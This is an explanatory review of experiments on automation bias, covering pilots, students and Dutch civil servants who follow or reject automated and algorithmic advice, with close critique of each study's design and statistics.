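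The later study mainly aimed to test a remedy. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw a continuously updated indication of its confidence in its current judgment. The second group stalled less often and was more willing to reverse a first response that wasn't working. This suggests that pilots will go against an aid if they have some idea of when to. The aid in Skitka's simulator gave students no such indication, but the gauges gave them better information, which they mostly didn't use.

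### Training, prompts and a second crew member

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried several other remedies in an experiment published in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. The experiment is also the second study in the NASA report. They used the same simulator and an aid with the same two kinds of fault, each of which again occurred six times, but there were only four flights. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs.

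The crews received one of three kinds of training. The first group learned that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, which had been the usual instruction. The second learned that they *must* check every directive. The third learned the same, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

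Only the explanation of the errors clearly helped. On average, crews with the usual training followed 3.84 of the six false directives (64%), crews who had to check followed 3.31 (55%), and crews who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 (43%). The researchers found no statistically reliable benefit from the obligation to check alone, or from the word on the screen.

In hindsight, it is easy to see why the prompt failed. It appeared beside both correct and false directives, so it did not indicate which ones needed checking, and people soon stop noticing a word that appears every time. The poor results from the instruction to check are more troubling, because many safety procedures consist of telling people to check.

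The trained crews had the same joystick, gauges and ten seconds, but they resisted more of the false directives. At least some of the errors behind the original 65% therefore came from how people chose to use their attention, rather than from the workload. The trained crews may merely have guessed what the researchers were looking for, in which case the benefit is less likely to appear in a real cockpit. Skitka's analysis covers only the two errors, so it is also unclear whether crews who had learned to distrust the aid rejected some of its correct directives.

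The training did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This makes sense if a directive can remind people to be suspicious. When the aid gives no directive, nothing prompts a trained person to check, and the only protection is to keep watching all the time.

The second crew member's failure to help is more surprising. If two people had watched the instruments independently and each had missed 31% of the unannounced events, the average across all crews, both would have missed only about 10%. The pairs missed far more than that. One reason may be that the co-pilot was busy too. The researchers gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to simulate a real co-pilot's other work, while the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. Both were responsible for monitoring, so each may have left it to the other, or both may have left it to the aid. The experiment can't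 distinguish between these explanations.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports two studies, one with students and one with commercial pilots, that tested whether people do better when they expect to answer for their performance. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly and made fewer errors.

In the 1998 study, the researchers tried to make pilots accountable as part of the experiment, but this had no significant effect on performance. They found a difference only afterwards, when they sorted the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Careful pilots may simply be the ones who both check their instruments and feel responsible for doing so. If so, airlines would not make other pilots careful by holding them more strictly to account.

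## Scenario studies: whether people miss the contradicting evidence or discount it

Students who followed a false directive in the flight simulator may have shown either the weak or the strong form of automation bias. In Skitka's account, a student who never looks at the gauge has cut the analysis short, while one who looks but still follows the aid has discounted the gauge.

The simulator couldn't separate these two accounts, because the researchers recorded which buttons the students pressed and not where they looked.

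A better display might prevent such errors if people miss the evidence, but it won't help if they see the evidence and discount it. Skitka thought discounting would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to correct.

Researchers have tried two ways of testing whether people miss the contradicting evidence or discount it. Skitka showed everyone the evidence so that nobody could miss it. A group in Berlin later hid it behind mouse clicks and recorded who opened it.

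### Two engines and two stated reliabilities

Skitka borrowed the method from research on judgment, in which people read a short story and answer questions about it. In the airplane scenario, 70 students imagined flying a commercial aircraft, hearing a bang, smelling smoke and finding the aircraft hard to handle. The flight computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The aircraft had only two engines, so turning off the wrong one might leave the pilot unable to reach an airport.

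Each student first had to correctly state what the computer and the gauges recommended, and then made 18 choices about the same emergency. In one version, the computer was right 50% of the time, the gauges were right 80% of the time and the nearest airport was quite far away. The only possible answers were "Turn off the # 1 Engine" and "Turn off the # 2 Engine".

The computer and the gauges could each be 50% reliable, 80% reliable, or at a top value that Skitka gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others. The airport was either near or far. The 18 choices covered every combination, so neither source had an overall advantage.

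Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students followed the computer in 50.5% of their choices. They mostly followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and the distance to the airport made no difference. When the two sources were equally reliable, students leaned slightly towards the computer, but not by enough to distinguish from chance.

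An average near zero doesn't rule out a small preference. Given the spread of the students' scores, the 95% confidence interval for the share of choices that followed the computer runs from about 46% to 55%. The study would probably have detected a general preference as strong as the simulator errors might suggest.

Students' individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka interprets this as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges, but students could also have produced these averages by always choosing the more reliable source and differing only in how they settled ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges in six, and the two were equal in six. A student who settled every tie in favour of the computer would follow it 12 times, for an average of 0.33. A student who settled ties in favour of the gauges would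 average −0.33. Neither would have made a mistake, because either choice is equally good in a tie. The averages don't prove that students chose this way, but they aren't evidence that anyone discounted better information.

### A car, a reactor and the preference for action

In the flight simulator, the aid's false directives were usually to press a button when the other instruments implied that students should do nothing. Some commission errors might therefore come from a preference for acting over doing nothing, which Skitka calls an action bias. The airplane scenario ruled out this explanation because both sources recommended shutting down an engine. Two further scenarios tested for an action bias.

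In the car scenario, 69 students imagined driving home late one evening in a new luxury car with an on-board computer. For half of them, the computer warned that the engine was overheating because it had no oil pressure and advised stopping at once, while the gauges showed normal readings. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing wrong, even when the driver asked it to check again. The students chose between "Pull over, and turn off the car" and "Keep driving home". The choices varied in how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and in whether the driver was in a safe, familiar neighbourhood or an unsafe part of town.

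In the nuclear scenario, 61 students supervised a shift at a power plant. Either the computer or the gauges indicated that the reactor core was overheating, and the other indicated that it was not. Students chose whether to shut the reactor down, which could leave thousands of people without electricity for hours. In some versions, failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release harmful radioactivity, and in others it posed no threat to health. Skitka says that students again made 18 choices, although the combinations listed total only eight.

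| Scenario | Students | Stated reliability of each source | What the computer advised | Choices that followed the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | 50%, 80%, or 90% or 99% | Shut down engine 1 | 50.5% |
| Car | 69 | 50%, 80% or 90% | Stop (half of students) or drive on | 49.5% |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 80% or 90% | Shut down (half of students) or keep running | 52% |

The percentages in the last column come from converting Skitka's average scores. None differs reliably from 50%, so students showed no general preference for the computer in any scenario.

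The students did prefer action. In the nuclear scenario, they shut the reactor down in about 68% of choices when the computer indicated a shutdown and in about 69% when the gauges did, so the source of the warning hardly mattered. The preference was stronger when inaction might release radioactivity, but it persisted when there was no threat to health.

In the car scenario, students preferred to stop when the neighbourhood was safe, but showed no overall preference between stopping and driving on when it was unsafe. The tendency to favour action appeared in eight of the nine combinations of computer and gauge reliability. The exception was the least reliable computer with the most reliable gauges, where students followed the gauges whether or not the gauges called for action.

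Skitka treats acting on the less reliable source as the less rational choice. That would be correct if the only aim were to be right as often as possible, but some mistakes in these stories have much worse consequences than others. Suppose an 80% reliable computer indicates that the reactor is overheating, 90% reliable gauges indicate that it isn't, and the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand. The chance of overheating is still 31%, by the formula given earlier for disagreeing sources. It is reasonable to accept a blackout lasting hours to avoid a 31% risk of releasing radioactivity. The risk would be much smaller in practice because real reactors rarely overheat, but the students had no figure for how rarely.

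The preference for shutting down a reactor that posed no threat to health is better evidence of a bias, because the blackout seems worse than the alternative. But a student might still reasonably have worried about wrecking the reactor.

Action bias could account for some of the errors in the flight simulator, where pressing an unnecessary button had little consequence for the student. Skitka suggested testing this in a simulator. But action bias can't account for all errors of this kind, because Sarter and Schroeder's pilots had to respond to the ice whatever their display recommended, and they still did worse with wrong advice than with none.

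Skitka also gave the students personality tests. Students who followed the computer more often were more closed-minded in the airplane scenario, less tolerant of ambiguity in the car scenario and more inclined to prefer order in the nuclear scenario. Each correlation was weak, at about 0.26, and none appeared in more than one study. The tests covered about ten traits, so one such correlation per study could easily arise by chance.

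### Recording what people open before they decide

Skitka concluded from the scenarios that students in the simulator had probably missed the contradicting evidence rather than discounted it, because similar students gave it full weight when they were certain to see it. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because it uses the choices of people reading a story to explain the errors of other people in a busy simulator.

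Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology obtained more direct evidence with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system controls oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions automatically, but parts of it occasionally fail. When a valve leaks, for instance, an alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator has to decide whether the diagnosis is right and order a repair.

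Each reading needed to check a diagnosis is hidden until the operator clicks on the relevant tank, flow meter or graph, and then it appears for ten seconds. Checking a diagnosis usually takes two to four readings, although some faults also require the operator to adjust the system and see what happens. The researchers know which readings each diagnosis requires, so they can tell from the clicks whether the operator opened all of them. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

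The participants were engineering students who had practised diagnosing faults for several hours. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it.

In one of these experiments (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), those participants had generally not checked it properly. Only a minority of the people who opened everything they needed to check the diagnosis still followed it.

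The error was far more common in a sister experiment from the same year, which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They analysed 23 students who dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes, the last of which the aid misdiagnosed. The wrong diagnosis was followed by 74% of the students. Four-fifths of those who followed it had left some of the necessary readings unopened, and the other fifth had opened them all.

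For the students who made the error, not checking was mostly a habit. On the first nine faults, when the aid was right every time, they had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis.

The aid had also failed to raise an alarm for two earlier faults, and half of the students had experienced such failures in training. That experience made them monitor the system more closely between alarms, but it didn't make them check diagnoses more thoroughly or follow the wrong one less often. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, so they can distrust one and still trust the other.

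### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues found many more people who had opened the evidence and still followed the aid. In the first of their two experiments, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Seven of these had skipped a necessary check, but the other 11 had opened all the evidence needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

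Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to identify. Action bias can't explain the difference either, since correct and incorrect diagnoses both lead to a repair order.

| Experiment | Students with an aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, skipped a necessary check | Of these, opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | 80% | 20% |
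| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 43% | 39% | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 12.5% | 55% | 45% |

The last two columns depend partly on how much people check in general. Bahner's students opened about 60% of the relevant readings on ordinary faults, which left many chances to err by not looking. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students opened more than 90% of the necessary readings, so most of the remaining errors would come from people who had looked. The groups are also small, making the percentages unstable estimates of how common each route to error is.

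The timing of their clicks suggests that the 11 students who opened everything missed the contradicting evidence rather than discounted it. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who accepted it spent about as long as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who accepted it checked the readings without taking in what they showed.

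The researchers ran the second experiment, with 88 students, to find out whether people miss contradicting evidence or discount it. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's last, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and how the values compared. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, six of them after an incomplete check. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth described the contradicting values correctly but couldn't give a clear reason for following the aid.

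An earlier paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*, reports the same results for the same 88 students, so it doesn't count as a replication.

If the students' reports are accurate, one person in 88 discounted the evidence. That is probably a minimum, because the method relies on memory. A student who noticed a low reading, decided to trust the aid and then misremembered the reading would be counted as not having taken it in. Three of the four students with faulty reports said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal when it was much lower. The flow would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been right, so the aid may have shaped what they read or what they remembered, though "normal" is also an obvious guess for someone who has forgotten. For the pilots who recalled nonexistent signs of an engine fire, it is also unclear whether the error was in what they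 saw or what they remembered.

The questions do not seem to have been too hard. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked. But the 77 had an advantage, because a reading that has just changed someone's mind is easier to remember.

Looking without seeing doesn't fit neatly into either of Skitka's accounts. The person doesn't cut the search short, but consults the evidence without ever weighing it against the aid's advice. In practice, this is closer to missing the evidence than to discounting it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise attributes most automation bias to a failure of attention.

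That review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The second experiment gives some evidence that experience can at least reduce it. Of the 44 students who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44, who had never seen it fail. The number of correct diagnoses the aid gave in between, five or 20, made no clear difference.

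### What equal visibility gains and what it removes

Skitka's scenarios test how people weigh evidence more cleanly than AutoCAMS does. Every student demonstrably knew what both sources recommended and could see how reliable each was, so a consistent preference for the computer would have been hard to attribute to inattention or faulty memory. The stated percentages also provided an exact benchmark, at least in the airplane scenario, where both options were drastic and equally active.

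But making the evidence equally visible removes the effort of looking for it. In the flight simulator, a student who checked a gauge had to take attention away from the joystick. In AutoCAMS, checking took several clicks while other tasks were waiting. Someone who would weigh both sources fairly may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort, especially after a long run of correct advice. The students who read the scenarios hadn't seen such a run and had nothing else to do, so their choices are weak evidence of how often people at work would follow a wrong directive.

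The scenarios also gave Skitka's students a percentage for the reliability of each source, so they didn't have to judge it themselves. Pilots rarely have such percentages outside an experiment. The students also answered a series of nearly identical questions in which little but the percentages changed, so it must have been obvious that the numbers were supposed to guide their answers. Someone who vaguely assumes that computers are usually right might discount a gauge in a cockpit and still pick 80% over 50% on a questionnaire. Asking each person a single question, about a scenario without percentages, would test that assumption better.

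Skitka found the results encouraging because they suggested that people would decide well if designers made other information as prominent as the aid's advice. This remedy seems promising for people who don't look at the other information, but it is less clear whether it would have helped the 11 students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues who had already opened every reading they needed.

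## Survey experiments: the same advice from an algorithm or from a human expert

The flight simulator experiments and Skitka's scenarios can't show whether people defer to a machine more than to a person who gives the same advice. Nobody in the simulators received the same false directive from a human colleague, and in Skitka's scenarios the computer's advice conflicted with gauges. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to make that comparison. Participants saw a numerical score that conflicted with a written evaluation. Some believed the score came from an algorithm, and the others believed it came from human experts.

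### Three teachers and one contract

Each participant had to decide which of three teachers should not have their contract renewed. For each teacher, they had a short written evaluation and a score that predicted the teacher's performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, with higher scores being better, and the instructions described the predictions as 95% accurate.

Based on the scores alone, the teacher with a 4 is the obvious one to let go. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc never paired the lowest score with the worst evaluation, so participants could follow the score or the evaluations, but not both.

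The researchers also used two levels of conflict between the sources. The arrangements below illustrate the difference.

| Teacher's score | Evaluation in a milder conflict | Evaluation in a sharper conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Middling | Best |
| 6 | Worst | Middling |
| 8 | Best | Worst |

In the milder arrangement, the score counts against the first teacher and the evaluation counts against the second, but both sources favour the third. In the sharper arrangement, the two sources rank the teachers in opposite orders. Using both levels is a sensible precaution, because if the evaluations always left no doubt about who should go, hardly anyone would follow the score from either the algorithm or the experts, and the two would appear equally influential for that reason alone.

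Each participant was randomly assigned to read about either an algorithm or a human expert. The score, claimed accuracy and evaluations were otherwise equivalent. Random assignment spreads people who admire computers and people who distrust them across both groups, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the source.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc coded each decision as 1 if the participant chose the teacher with the lowest score and 0 if the participant chose either of the other two. The adherence rate is the average of these codes. The 0s therefore include any participants who went against both the score and the evaluations and picked the remaining teacher for some other reason.

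If participants followed the algorithm more often than they followed the human experts, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc would count the difference as automation bias. This test is narrower than the one in Skitka's simulator, where following a directive that contradicted an infallible gauge was a mistake whoever gave the directive.

### How often people followed the score

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the human experts |
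|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 people in the Netherlands | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 people in the Netherlands | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 Dutch civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the studies found automation bias. In the first two, the differences were tiny and went in opposite directions. In the third, the civil servants followed the algorithm only slightly more than half as often as they followed the experts.

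Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the third study as support for their earlier finding. It supports the conclusion that people don't favour algorithms, but it doesn't fit the stronger claim that the source makes no difference. If about half of the civil servants were in each group, a gap of 3.8 percentage points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The civil servants seem to have been warier of the algorithm than of the experts, probably because of a recent scandal over government algorithms. The researchers use the same scandal to explain another of their results.

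The low adherence in every group is at least as striking as the comparison between groups. Random choice would pick the teacher with the lowest score a third of the time, and participants picked that teacher far less often. They evidently read the evaluations and gave them a lot of weight.

### What the missing difference means

People may defer strongly to both sources even when an experiment finds no difference between them. In *Replication Report* (2025), Deer, Krishna and Zhang used the original data to reproduce the main results of an experiment by Leib and colleagues on advice and dishonesty. Advice that encouraged dishonesty increased dishonest behaviour by about 15% compared with no advice, and telling people whether the advice came from AI or from humans made no difference. Comparing only the two sources would not have shown the increase.

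In the teacher studies, less than an eighth of the participants in any group followed the score. This limits how much deference the comparison could have missed, even if everyone who followed the score did so without thinking. By comparison, the students in Skitka's first simulator experiment followed about 65% of the false directives.

The instructions gave an accuracy figure for the score but not for the evaluations, so neither following the score nor following the evaluations was provably a mistake.

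The earlier calculation for a navigation device and a passer-by applies here with little change. Suppose the score points to the right teacher to let go in 95% of cases and the evaluations do so in 80%. If each of the three teachers is equally likely to be the right one, and the two sources err independently and at random, the score is right in about 81% of the cases where they disagree.

On these assumptions, the small minority who followed the score chose better, and the large majority who went against it relied too little on good advice. The majority would have been right only if the evaluations were more accurate than the score's 95%, which seems unlikely for short written evaluations.

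Participants had some good reasons not to reason this way, though. It isn't clear what 95% accuracy means for a score out of ten. It could mean that the score identifies the weakest teacher 95% of the time, or that most teachers score within a point or so of their prediction, which would make a two-point difference less informative. Participants may also have doubted that anybody can predict a teacher's performance that well. Ending a teacher's employment because of a number is also hard to justify to that teacher when the written evidence favours them. A participant who cared about this might have wanted much stronger evidence than one who only wanted to be right as often as possible.

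For these reasons, the teacher studies can't establish how much people *should* have followed the score. But if the algorithm and the experts are equally accurate and nothing else distinguishes them, someone who follows one and rejects the other is making a mistake in at least one of the two cases.

But participants may interpret the same accuracy figure differently for a machine than for a person. An accuracy of 95% would be extraordinary for a human expert, whereas many people expect a computer to be nearly perfect. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite earlier research in which people penalised algorithms more than humans for errors and imperfections. They argue that a high but imperfect accuracy rate may therefore increase an algorithm's influence less than it increases a person's, particularly when people expect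 to answer for their decisions and so examine the advice more critically. In their own experiment, they showed the accuracy rate to only some participants, for both human and algorithmic advisers.

A similar variation would improve the teacher task. Stating the same accuracy for the algorithm and the expert makes the comparison fairer. But if people normally assume that algorithms are more accurate, it also removes one of the main reasons for deferring to them. The comparison would still detect a preference for machines as such, but it would miss a preference that comes from overrating them. Mosier and Skitka proposed such overrating as a cause of automation bias.

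### How large a bias could remain

The first two studies also do not rule out a moderate bias. We can estimate how large it could be by combining them and expressing the result as an odds ratio. The odds of following the score are the probability of following it divided by the probability of not following it, so if 10.5% of people follow it, the odds are about 0.117. The odds ratio is the odds for the algorithm divided by the odds for the experts, and it equals 1 if the source makes no difference.

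Studies 1 and 2 together give an odds ratio of 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48). About 10.5% of participants in those studies followed the experts, so the interval is compatible with about 8% to 15% following the algorithm.

An increase from 10.5% to 15% would matter to a school system that made many such decisions. For every 1,000 conflicts between the score and the evaluations, more than 40 additional teachers would lose their contracts because the score came from an algorithm. A study would need about 860 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Study 1 had about 300 in each group and study 2 about 450, so either could easily have missed it.

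The data rule out a very large effect. If the algorithm had doubled adherence, the combined studies would almost certainly have shown it. Adding the civil servants would pull the odds ratio below 1 and make a bias towards algorithms look even less likely. But their choices differed so much from those in the earlier studies that an average over all three wouldn't describe any of the groups well.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point to a 2022 study of public decisions by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, in which people had remarkably high trust in algorithmic risk assessments compared with assessments by human experts. This held even when the researchers told them that the algorithm did no better than laypeople. These results don't necessarily conflict with the teacher studies, because people can trust an algorithm more than an expert in general and still side with a written evaluation that contradicts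 it. But they do suggest that the teacher studies found no difference partly because of the task.

Despite their result, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it is too early to dismiss concerns about automation bias in government, because officials may come to trust algorithms more with repeated use. In the teacher studies, each participant made a decision about an unfamiliar score and never learned whether it had been right.

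### When the advice fits a stereotype

Study 2 also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. The researchers varied the ethnic background suggested by the name of the teacher with the lowest score. People of Moroccan descent are a negatively stereotyped minority in the Netherlands. If selective adherence occurs, participants should be more willing to accept a low prediction for a teacher with a Moroccan name.

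Participants were somewhat more likely to follow the score when the low-scored teacher had a Moroccan name (12.3%, compared with 8.6% otherwise). This pattern did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the human experts.

This comparison doesn't require deciding which source deserved more trust. The right policy may have been to follow the score every time or never to follow it, but under either policy a teacher's contract would not depend on the teacher's name. A difference between the two rates is therefore evidence of bad judgment, even though nobody can say which individual decisions were wrong.

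Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the difference to motivated reasoning. People more readily accept information that agrees with what they already believe, and they look harder for faults in information that doesn't. On this account, a participant who half expects a Moroccan teacher to do badly sees a score of 4 as confirmation and discounts the favourable evaluation. If another teacher gets the same score, the participant sees the evaluation as a reason to doubt it. Green and Chen found a comparable pattern in an experiment with real defendants' cases, where risk scores had more influence when they raised the estimated risk of a Black defendant.

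The higher rate might also come from discrimination unrelated to the advice. Participants who wanted to dismiss the Moroccan teacher regardless of the score would also have chosen the low-scored teacher more often in that condition, and the coding would have recorded this as adherence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often people chose the same teacher based on the evaluations alone. If the name made a difference of 3.7 points without any score, the score would have added nothing. If the difference appeared only with the score, it would look much more like selective use of the advice. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to remove the scores.

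The statistical evidence is also weak. A two-sided test for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 0.083, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in twelve if names had no effect. A one-sided test for greater adherence with the Moroccan name gives 0.042, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

One-sided tests are legitimate when researchers have predicted the direction in advance, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had good theoretical reasons to do. But a researcher who uses one can't then treat a difference in the opposite direction as a discovery. This result is so close to the significance threshold that its credibility depends mostly on whether it replicates.

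### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

The earlier pattern did not recur in study 3, where 5.0% of the civil servants followed the score when the low-scored teacher had a Moroccan name, compared with 8.3% otherwise. If the groups were of similar size, a reversal this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

The researchers carried out this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Over several years, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. Its tools included an algorithm that estimated the risk of errors or fraud in benefit applications and treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

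Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as a real example of the biases they were studying. They suggest it had also made civil servants more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias, which would explain why selective adherence disappeared.

The explanation fits the results quite well, because adherence fell mainly in the two situations that most resemble the scandal. Between study 2 and study 3, adherence to the algorithm fell from 10.8% to 4.8%, while adherence to the experts barely changed, from 9.5% to 8.6%. Adherence also fell from 12.3% to 5.0% when the low-scored teacher had a Moroccan name, but only from 8.6% to 8.3% when the teacher did not. If civil servants had become more sceptical of scores in general, we would expect all four rates to fall noticeably.

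However, the third study differed from the second in its participants as well as its timing. Civil servants may have more experience of formal decisions and stronger norms against discrimination, and they may always have been more suspicious of such scores. They may also have guessed the purpose of a survey about a Moroccan teacher and an algorithm, especially when newspapers were covering the subject heavily. Someone who guesses the purpose can answer carefully in a survey and still act differently at work, with fifty files to process before the end of the day.

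Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by repeating the task with Dutch civil servants now that the scandal is several years old, or with civil servants in a country that had no such scandal. If the effect of the scandal has faded, the Dutch civil servants should respond more like the participants in study 2. If the difference comes from being a civil servant, both groups should respond more like those in study 3.

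The reversal is still a bias, because the civil servants' decisions depended on the teacher's name. They may have worried about repeating the injustice of the scandal and so demanded more evidence before letting a Moroccan teacher go. This would be understandable, but the teacher who loses the contract instead has reason to object. Together, the two studies don't support a stable tendency to follow advice that fits the stereotype. On a rough calculation that assumes equal groups, the opposite effects almost cancel out, and the gap between them is too large to dismiss as chance.

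The civil servants' reluctance to follow the algorithm might likewise have more than one source. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes between people who avoid an algorithm because they think it is less able and people who dislike choosing one even when they don't doubt its ability. Information about accuracy should help with the first group but not the second. The civil servants had read that the algorithm and the experts were both 95% accurate. Either they didn't believe this about the algorithm, which would be reasonable after the scandal, or they believed it and still felt uncomfortable about ending a contract on an algorithm's advice. The teacher task has no question that would distinguish between these explanations.

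### Making people answer for the decision

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a follow-up study of whether people follow advice less selectively when they know before deciding that they will have to justify their decision. The study repeats their earlier one and randomly assigns some participants to this condition, called "pre-decisional accountability". Psychologists have found that people often reason more carefully under such conditions. The conference abstract describes the design but gives no results.

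Accountability could make participants read the evaluations more closely and notice that they were about to treat a Moroccan teacher differently, or it could make them follow the score more often, because a prediction that is supposedly 95% accurate is easy to cite in their defence. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a related worry among ethicists that officials will rely too much on algorithms if they expect punishment for departing from a recommendation. An official who follows the algorithm and is wrong can put some of the blame on it.

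The effect of accountability depends on what people expect to have to explain. People who must explain how they reached a decision have reason to look at all the evidence, but if they must explain only why they disagreed with the algorithm, it is safest to agree. Mosier and Skitka's own research is only somewhat encouraging. Pilots who felt accountable for their use of automation made fewer errors, but an attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect.

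A convincing test would have to be very large, because the name made a difference of only 3.7 percentage points in study 2. Even if accountability removed that difference completely, an experiment would need roughly 8,000 participants to have a good chance of showing that the accountable group was less selective. A smaller experiment might well find no effect even if accountability works.

### When a human expert contradicts the algorithm

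In the teacher studies, each participant saw advice from either the algorithm or the expert, alongside the written evaluations. Another way to compare the two is to show participants both and have the expert contradict the algorithm, so that the contradicting evidence is itself a recommendation.

In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) asked 804 people to imagine making a critical investment decision with the help of a website. The participants were aged 21 to 60 and had some experience of the stock market or an interest in investing. The website displayed two recommendations for the same stock side by side, one from an algorithm called Invest-AI and the other from a group of analysts. For half of the participants, the algorithm recommended buying and the analysts recommended selling. For the other half, the recommendations were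 reversed, so a general preference for buying couldn't make either source look more popular.

The participants rated how far they intended to follow each recommendation, but they never had to buy or sell. They rated three statements for each source on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.98 for the algorithm and 3.73 for the analysts.

The published averages, standard deviations and correlation imply that the true gap is probably between about 0.13 and 0.37 points. That suggests a slight preference for the algorithm, but hardly automation bias. The average for the algorithm was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so participants as a group were not eager to follow it. They also didn't know how accurate either source was, so preferring the algorithm could have been sensible.

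The descriptions of the two sources also differed slightly. Participants read that Invest-AI learned from the stock's price and volume history and its fundamentals, which are basic facts about the company's finances, and that the analysts used the latest financial statements and the same kind of historical records. Although these inputs are similar, a "proprietary AI algorithm" that learns from data may sound more sophisticated than a group of analysts with a contact address. Participants also had to guess which source was better, whereas the teacher studies gave matching accuracy figures for both.

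A more basic problem is that the ratings don't make people choose between the sources. A person can't follow advice to buy a stock and advice to sell it, so a forced choice would mean rejecting one source. But people who rated the algorithm higher also tended to rate the analysts higher, with a correlation of 0.37. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a general readiness to take investment advice as well as a preference between the sources.

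The results for risk show the same pattern. Pal and colleagues divided participants at the median by their willingness to take risks. The risk-takers rated the algorithm 4.39 and the analysts 4.17, while the cautious participants rated them 3.57 and 3.28. The risk-takers therefore gave higher ratings to both recommendations, even though the two were opposites. One plausible reason is that cautious people would rather do nothing, which a rating scale allows but a forced choice does not. The gap between the sources was similar in the two groups, at 0.22 and 0.29 points, so willingness to take risks had little effect on which source people preferred.

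Attitudes towards each source predicted the ratings much better. Participants who appreciated algorithms gave the algorithm an average of 4.71, while those averse to them gave it 2.98. Participants with a favourable attitude towards human experts gave the analysts 4.42, while the others gave them 2.99. People may therefore resolve such conflicts in favour of the source they already trusted.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Pal and colleagues measured attitudes rather than assigning them, and asked about them only after participants had seen the recommendations and rated their intentions. One question asked whether using algorithm-based systems for investment decisions was a good idea. Someone who had just expressed an intention to follow the algorithm would probably agree, if only to be consistent. Attitude and intention scores for the algorithm correlated at 0.69, and at least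 part of that correlation may be due to the similarity of the questions.

People who liked both algorithms and human experts rated the algorithm highest, at 4.80 on average, even though they had just seen an expert contradict its recommendation. People who liked experts and disliked algorithms rated it lowest, at 2.88. Pal and colleagues had expected the highest ratings from people who liked algorithms and disliked experts, and they suggest that the contradiction probably didn't trouble people who liked both. This is possible, but the scale also let those people rate the algorithm without resolving the contradiction. The statistical evidence for this combined effect was also fragile, with a p-value just above the conventional threshold in one of the checks that used different control variables.

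A forced-choice version would be easy to build from the same materials. Participants would read that both sources had been right equally often, and would then have to buy or sell. If they had no preference between the sources, about half would side with the algorithm, since the design already alternates which source recommends buying. A second group could see the same disagreement, but with a second team of analysts in place of the algorithm. Comparing the groups would show whether any departure from half came from the word "algorithm" or from something else in how the website presented that recommendation.

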